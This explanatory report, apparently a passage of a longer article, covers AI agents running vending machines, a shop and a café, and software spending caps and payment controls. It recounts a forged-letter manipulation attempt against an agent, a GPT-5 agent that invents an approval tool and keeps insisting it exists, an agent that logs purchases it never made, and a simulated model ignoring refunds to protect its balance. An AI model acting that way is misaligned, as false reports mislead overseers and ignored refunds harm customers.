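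*Fortune*’s newsroom tried something similar in 2026, with about 25 editors and reporters. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an Andon Labs agent called Vendo had to buy supplies for a conference. An editor forged a letter from the hotel that named senior staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo refused, and it also refused to buy firearms and marijuana.

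One failed forgery is weak evidence that agents have become harder to fool, especially since *Fortune*'s staff had less time and fewer people than the *Journal*'s. Vendo also kept poor records, and an agent can't check a bill against its receipts if its records are wrong. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

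### A shop, a café and the simulated scores

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. In San Francisco, it gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, a corporate card and $100,000 to open a shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty about five months later, with $60,000 left and revenue far below the cost of running the AI. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna often reordered products that weren't selling, as Kimi K3 had done in AutoVend.

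A Stockholm café run by an AI agent had spent most of its budget of more than $21,000 by mid-May 2026 and taken in about $5,700, according to Associated Press figures cited by The Hustle. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that poor purchasing decisions showed up in the numbers, despite its cheerful headline. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that the agent ordered 120 eggs in its first week of buying stock, although the café had no stove. It later ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling.

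New shops and cafés often lose money at first, even with competent owners, so the totals alone don't prove that the agents were careless. The eggs were cheap and well within the budget, but they are better evidence of carelessness because the agent could have avoided the mistake by asking staff one question.

The simulations got the general direction right, since simulated balances and real vending results both improved between 2025 and 2026. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Lichtenberg that the office machine was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. Andon Labs now offers its agent platform to others, so he has an interest in that view. But he also said that the café and the shop are messier and that agents do best in simple operations, so a good score with one simulated vending machine is weak evidence of how well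 an agent would run a café.

There appears to be no published comparison of a model's simulated balance with its revenue from a real machine. The agents' mistakes also differ between simulations and real offices. In the Arena, Claude Opus 5 ignored refund requests to protect its balance, whereas the agents in real offices mostly gave refunds, credit and free stock to anyone who kept asking. This may be partly because the office agents were older models with gentler prompts. The customers probably also contributed, since a simulated customer sends an email about a refund, while a journalist in a real office may argue for hours and forge documents.

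The models in AutoVend earned far more than they cost to run, but Luna cost more to run than the shop's total sales. A profit score that leaves out running costs can therefore make a business look successful when its owner is losing money.

### Limits outside the agent

All these agents had budgets, but software can also enforce a limit without relying on the agent. Khan's catalogue of budget overruns shows how such limits fail. The agents in it were paying for calls to language models rather than for goods, and most of the losses were modest. One user spent $235 in four days, and another lost about $2,150. The developers often fixed the fault within a day or two, but only after someone had lost money.

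Some of the software had no spending cap. Developers sometimes limit the number of steps instead, which is a poor substitute because one step can cost far more than another. When Khan tested step limits against a cap of about half a cent, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap with the model that wrote the most.

Other software had a cap but checked it too late. Two common tools add up the cost after each call returns, so they always allow one call that exceeds the limit. For a model call, the overrun might be a few cents. A purchasing agent with a similar tool could spend $90 of a $100 budget and then order a $900 monitor, and the tool would block only the next order.

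Khan's own program checks the budget before each call. It sets aside an upper estimate of the cost and refuses the call if the remaining budget can't cover it. In 382 live sessions, spending never exceeded the cap. However, the default estimate is four to six times the actual cost, so with $10 left, the program might refuse a call that would have cost $2 because it had estimated $12. The program is also less dependable with models whose price includes hidden reasoning, since nobody can put a firm upper limit on that reasoning in advance. The cost of goods is easier to estimate because the seller normally quotes a price, although a delivery fee can still appear later.

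A third kind of failure occurs when several agents share one budget. Suppose two agents share $100. Both check the balance, and each orders a $60 item. Each order is within the balance the agent saw, but together they cost $120. When Khan reproduced this pattern in ordinary code, the agents overspent in all 30 trials. One solution is a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the balance and spend. Khan's solution is to make the budget impossible to copy. To give two agents money, a program has to split the $100, for example into $60 and $40, and the original $100 no longer exists. If a programmer writes code that spends it anyway, the program won't compile. Both solutions prevented all overspending in the test.

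With a single agent, a four-line counter did as well as Khan's whole program. Enforcing a limit on total spending therefore takes little code, provided that the developer checks the total before each payment and counts all the agents' spending together.

### How much a cap can replace training

Four lines of code can enforce a budget, so training an agent to respect one is unnecessary if the only goal is to keep its total spending below a set number. The code works with any model, whether the agent overspends through bad arithmetic, a trick or indifference. Training can't guarantee that an agent will stay within budget, and Lamb and colleagues recommend a cutoff in deployment even for agents they had trained to do so.

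A spending cap doesn't do much more than that, because most of the bad spending in these cases was under the limit. The duplicate payments in the benchmark were within budget, as were the eggs. A cap also has to be large enough for the work. Luna needed a large budget to open a shop, and a limit of $100,000 allows many bad purchases. Limiting each order helps only a little. With a limit of $80 per purchase, the *Journal*'s agent could have spent $960 of its $1,000 on 12 useless orders.

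A cap can also cause waste. An agent may buy the wall mount and the cable, then run out of money before it buys the monitor. To avoid this, it has to plan for the limit from the start, which requires either training or a planner such as INTENT.

Software outside the agent can check individual payments as well as add up totals. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before each payment. A program could compare every charge with earlier purchases and the seller's listed price, and block any that looked wrong. In their benchmark, 110 of the 175 failures had a main cause that these two checks address. If all 110 runs had succeeded, the overall pass rate would have risen from 82% to 93%. That is an upper bound, because an agent whose payment is blocked may still fail the task.

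Such checks work less well in an ordinary shop. Someone who orders two identical monitors may want two, so the program has to ask. Many sellers change their prices from day to day, so there is no fixed list price to compare with. The canned tomatoes were the wrong thing to buy, but no simple rule would have caught the mistake, because the price was right and they arrived as ordered.

Human approval is the usual fallback. On one of Andon Labs' machines, a reviewer stopped an agent from sending a pointless licensing proposal to MIT. But reviewers depend partly on what the agent tells them. An Andon Labs agent running on GPT-5 told staff that it used an internal tool to fill an Amazon basket and stop at the final button, so that a person could approve the order. The tool did not exist, but the agent described its inputs in detail and kept insisting it was real when an employee challenged the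 claim.

Payment systems are starting to include spending controls. With x402, a client can authorise payments one request at a time. Khan describes a service that refuses further requests once the agent's wallet is empty. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, the user digitally signs a statement of what the agent may buy. The statement can include a price limit for purchases the user won't be there to approve.

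A signed statement is most useful in deciding who pays when something goes wrong. In the cases above, the company that had set up the agent nearly always paid, and it had often agreed to bear the loss as part of an experiment. A private user with an unwanted order would have to argue with the seller, the payment company or the agent's developer. If the user signed for one shirt under $30 and the agent bought two, the record proves that the agent exceeded its authorisation. If the agent bought one shirt for $29 and the user dislikes it, the record shows that the purchase was authorised, and the user has to rely on the shop's returns policy.
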